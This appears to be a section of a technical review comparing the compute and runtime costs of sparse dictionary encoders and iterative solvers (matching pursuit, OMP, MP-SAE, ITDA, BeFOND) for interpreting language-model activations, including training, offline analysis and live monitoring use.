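A solver can avoid most of the repeated scoring by computing the inner products between all pairs of atoms in advance. When matching pursuit picks atom $i$, the score of every other atom $j$ falls by $s_i\,(d_j^\top d_i)$, so updating all the scores with the stored inner products takes $m$ operations instead of $mn$. The first scoring takes 75 million operations, and the 84 updates that follow add only 2.8 million. The total is about 78 million, slightly more than the encoder takes. The solver can also track its error without computing the residual, because each step lowers the squared error by $s_i^2$ when the atoms have length one.

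The table needs a lot of memory. For 32,768 atoms, it has about a billion entries and takes 4.3 GB at four bytes each, compared with 0.3 GB for the dictionary. Its size grows with the square of the number of atoms. Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND with dictionaries of 524,288 atoms, for which the table would need 1.1 TB. They avoided the table by multiplying by the dictionary twice at each inference step.

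The table also reduces running time by a smaller factor than it reduces operations, because each activation in a batch chooses different atoms and so needs different rows of the table, whereas the whole batch can share one read of the dictionary. Building the table takes about as many operations as it saves over 390 activations. This is negligible for a fixed dictionary, but during training the table must be rebuilt whenever the atoms change.

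OMP and gradient pursuit save less because they change many coefficients at each step. Each step's score update from the table takes $m$ operations for each atom chosen so far, which adds up to about 120 million over 85 steps, still far below 6.4 billion. The table can also help FISTA, but with more than about 4,600 active latents, using it would take more arithmetic than two multiplications by the dictionary.

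### Why GPUs run these algorithms slowly

A GPU can do thousands of multiplications at once, but matching pursuit can't score the atoms for its second step until it has chosen the first atom and subtracted its contribution. Each step therefore runs several small programs one after another, and each takes time to start and to read its data from memory. Encoding many activations together reduces this overhead per activation, but the intermediate results take up memory, which limits the batch size.

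Mendoza-Smith measured encoding speed on an A10G GPU, using dictionaries of 4,096 atoms for Pythia-70M and codes with 64 latents. In the Expander dictionaries, $d$ is the number of non-zero entries per atom.

| Dictionary | Encoder, tokens per second | OMP, tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, $d = 7$ | 1,798,710 | 11,587 | 155 |
| Expander, $d = 50$ | 1,916,684 | 2,245 | 854 |
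| Expander, $d = 200$ | 1,930,422 | 542 | 3,556 |
| Dense, 512 entries per atom | 2,249,358 | 207 | 10,867 |

Custom GPU programs for the sparsest dictionary raised the speed of iterative encoding to 13,305 tokens per second, 135 times slower than the encoder. This is about twice the slowdown expected from 64 steps. For the dense dictionary, the slowdown is 170 times what would be expected from the step count.

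The 64 sequential steps, to which Mendoza-Smith attributes the slowdown, don't explain why OMP was 56 times slower on the dense dictionary than on the sparsest, because all four dictionaries need 64 steps. A more likely cause is the software, which fetches each atom's non-zero entries individually. This works well for 7 entries but badly for 512, where an ordinary matrix multiplication would be faster. OMP also ran out of memory on the dense dictionary with batches of 1,024 activations and had to use batches of 256. If each OMP step took as long as one encoder pass, OMP would process about 35,000 tokens per second on the dense dictionary, so the measured speed of 207 reflects this implementation more than OMP itself.

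Choosing several atoms before recalculating the residual reduces the number of sequential rounds. The next table gives the times for the sparsest dictionary, using the special GPU programs. Every run ends with 64 atoms.

| Atoms per round | Rounds | Time for 1,024 activations | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 77.0 ms | 135 |
| 4 | 16 | 19.0 ms | 33 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.8 ms | 8.4 |
| 64 | 1 | 1.5 ms | 2.6 |

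Encoding time is almost proportional to the number of rounds, at about 1.2 ms each. Choosing four atoms at a time is four times as fast as OMP and kept nearly all of its benefit in the earlier reconstruction results. With $d = 50$, it was more than three times as fast and raised the relative error only from 0.380 to 0.390. Choosing several atoms at once is safer when they have few non-zero entries, because they seldom share many of them. Dense atoms might need smaller groups.

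### Training times

Training an MP-SAE on Gemma-2-2B with a residual threshold took about 24 hours on one H100 GPU, compared with about 2 hours for an ordinary SAE with the same width and training data. Without a suitable threshold and a limit on the number of steps, training could take over 100 hours.

The MP-SAE with exactly 85 steps per input trained more than three times faster than the one with a threshold, although both had an average L0 of about 85. This is likely because a batch has to keep running until its slowest activation finishes. The threshold version allowed up to 300 steps, 3.5 times as many.

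The slower version took about 12 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE, far less than you would expect from the number of operations in encoding. Training also includes work that both methods need, such as obtaining activations from the language model, so the difference in encoding time matters less.

ITDA, which stores activations as atoms instead of learning atoms by gradient descent, takes much less compute to train. Leask and colleagues say it takes 1% of an SAE's training time, but their figures for GPT-2 Small are 8 minutes for an ITDA dictionary and 2 to 8 hours for an SAE, which is between 2% and 7%. The 1% figure is closer to the saving in training tokens.

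The saving in tokens matters most for large language models. Leask and colleagues trained ITDA dictionaries for the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a consumer GPU, using a million activations they had already collected. Training ITDA takes little computation, but encoding a new activation still takes one multiplication by the whole dictionary for each atom in the code.

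BeFOND also needs few tokens, but it takes much longer to process each one. Vafaii and colleagues timed both methods on the first million training tokens, using eight H200 GPUs. With 16,384 atoms, BeFOND took 33 seconds and BatchTopK took 2.7. With 524,288 atoms, they took 989 and 70 seconds, so BeFOND took 12 to 14 times as long across the range.

Iterative inference may not be the main reason. The mean-field baseline, which uses 20 inference steps, took about as long as BatchTopK, though it ran on different software and used smaller batches. BeFOND used up to 100 steps and also solves systems of equations to update its dictionary. But it doesn't have to store the results of every inference step, because its dictionary update doesn't backpropagate through them.

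BeFOND needs fewer tokens, but that doesn't necessarily save time. At the measured speed, the 6 million tokens it needed to match the best Gemma Scope SAE with 524,288 atoms at one-latent probing would take about 100 minutes. BatchTopK roughly matched the same score after 50 million tokens, which would take about 58 minutes. Both estimates exclude the time to collect activations. If running the language model takes most of the time, as it can with a very large model, BeFOND's smaller token requirement becomes an advantage.

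### Accuracy for a given amount of computation

O'Neill and colleagues compared methods by the total floating-point operations (FLOPs) each used, counting multiplications and additions separately. On synthetic data, they measured how closely the codes matched the true ones as computation increased.

When the encoders trained on the true codes, multilayer encoders overtook the SAE encoder's best score at about the same total training compute, whatever their hidden-layer width. Wider encoders learned in fewer steps, but each step took more computation. In the larger run, with 1,000 features, the multilayer encoders moved ahead at about $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs. An SAE encoder is therefore the better choice when little training compute is available, but after that point more training doesn't let it catch up.

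When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, full sparse coding reached the highest score with about as many FLOPs as a multilayer encoder with 256 hidden units. This comparison is less reliable because the published formula for sparse coding counts the multiplication by the dictionary once for the whole dataset instead of once for each input. The dictionary also had only 16 atoms in 8 dimensions, so multiplying by it takes just 128 operations, and the small increase in computation reported here may not carry over to language models.

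For ITO, the formula gives about four FLOPs per dictionary entry in each iteration, or two multiplications by the dictionary. ITO needs no additional training, but 100 iterations take about 100 times as much computation as one full pass through an SAE's encoder and decoder.

A multilayer encoder can be more powerful than the SAE encoder and faster than iterative encoding. The one that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small needs about 11.5 times as many operations as the SAE encoder, roughly the same as 11 or 12 steps of matching pursuit. But it does them in two large matrix multiplications, which a GPU can run much more efficiently than a dozen steps that must run in sequence.

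### Training, offline analysis and live use

Training happens once, so a slowdown of 4 to 14 times may be acceptable for one dictionary. It becomes a serious obstacle when researchers want to compare many settings, repeat each run to measure variation, or train on billions of tokens. Training the slower MP-SAE on a billion tokens would take more than three days on one H100, compared with under seven hours for an ordinary SAE. Researchers can avoid the training slowdown by training an ordinary SAE and replacing its encoder afterwards.

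In offline analysis, researchers encode a fixed set of activations and can save the codes. Estimating a reconstruction error takes only about 5,000 tokens, which even the slow dense version of OMP would encode in 24 seconds. For larger datasets, the implementation matters a great deal. At the speeds measured on the A10G, encoding a billion tokens would take about 9 minutes with the encoder of the sparsest Expander SAE, about 21 hours with OMP, and 56 days with OMP on the dense dictionary.

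Saved codes don't help when an experiment keeps changing the activations. SAEBench's two intervention tests were too slow to run on MP-SAEs, probably because the tests were designed for encoding that takes almost no time.

The relative increase in computation also depends on the size of the language model. A model performs roughly one operation per parameter for each token, so Gemma-2-2B needs about 2 billion. An SAE encoder at one layer adds about 4% to this, while 85 steps of matching pursuit add about three times the model's computation. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 40 pursuit steps over ITDA's 17,939 atoms add only about 8%. This is why Leask and colleagues needed more computation to collect activations than to encode them.

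Live use is the most demanding because the codes have to be ready while the model runs. For monitoring alone, the solver can run alongside the model, as long as it keeps up with the stream of tokens. If the code determines a change to the activation, the model has to wait for the solver. Text generation makes this worse because the model produces one token at a time, leaving few activations to encode together. Mendoza-Smith recommends the trained encoder for live use and OMP for offline analysis.

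A monitoring system could also use both, encoding every token with the SAE's encoder and running the solver only on tokens that need a closer look. If the solver is 135 times slower and runs on 1% of tokens, the average encoding time per token rises to about 2.4 times that of the encoder alone.
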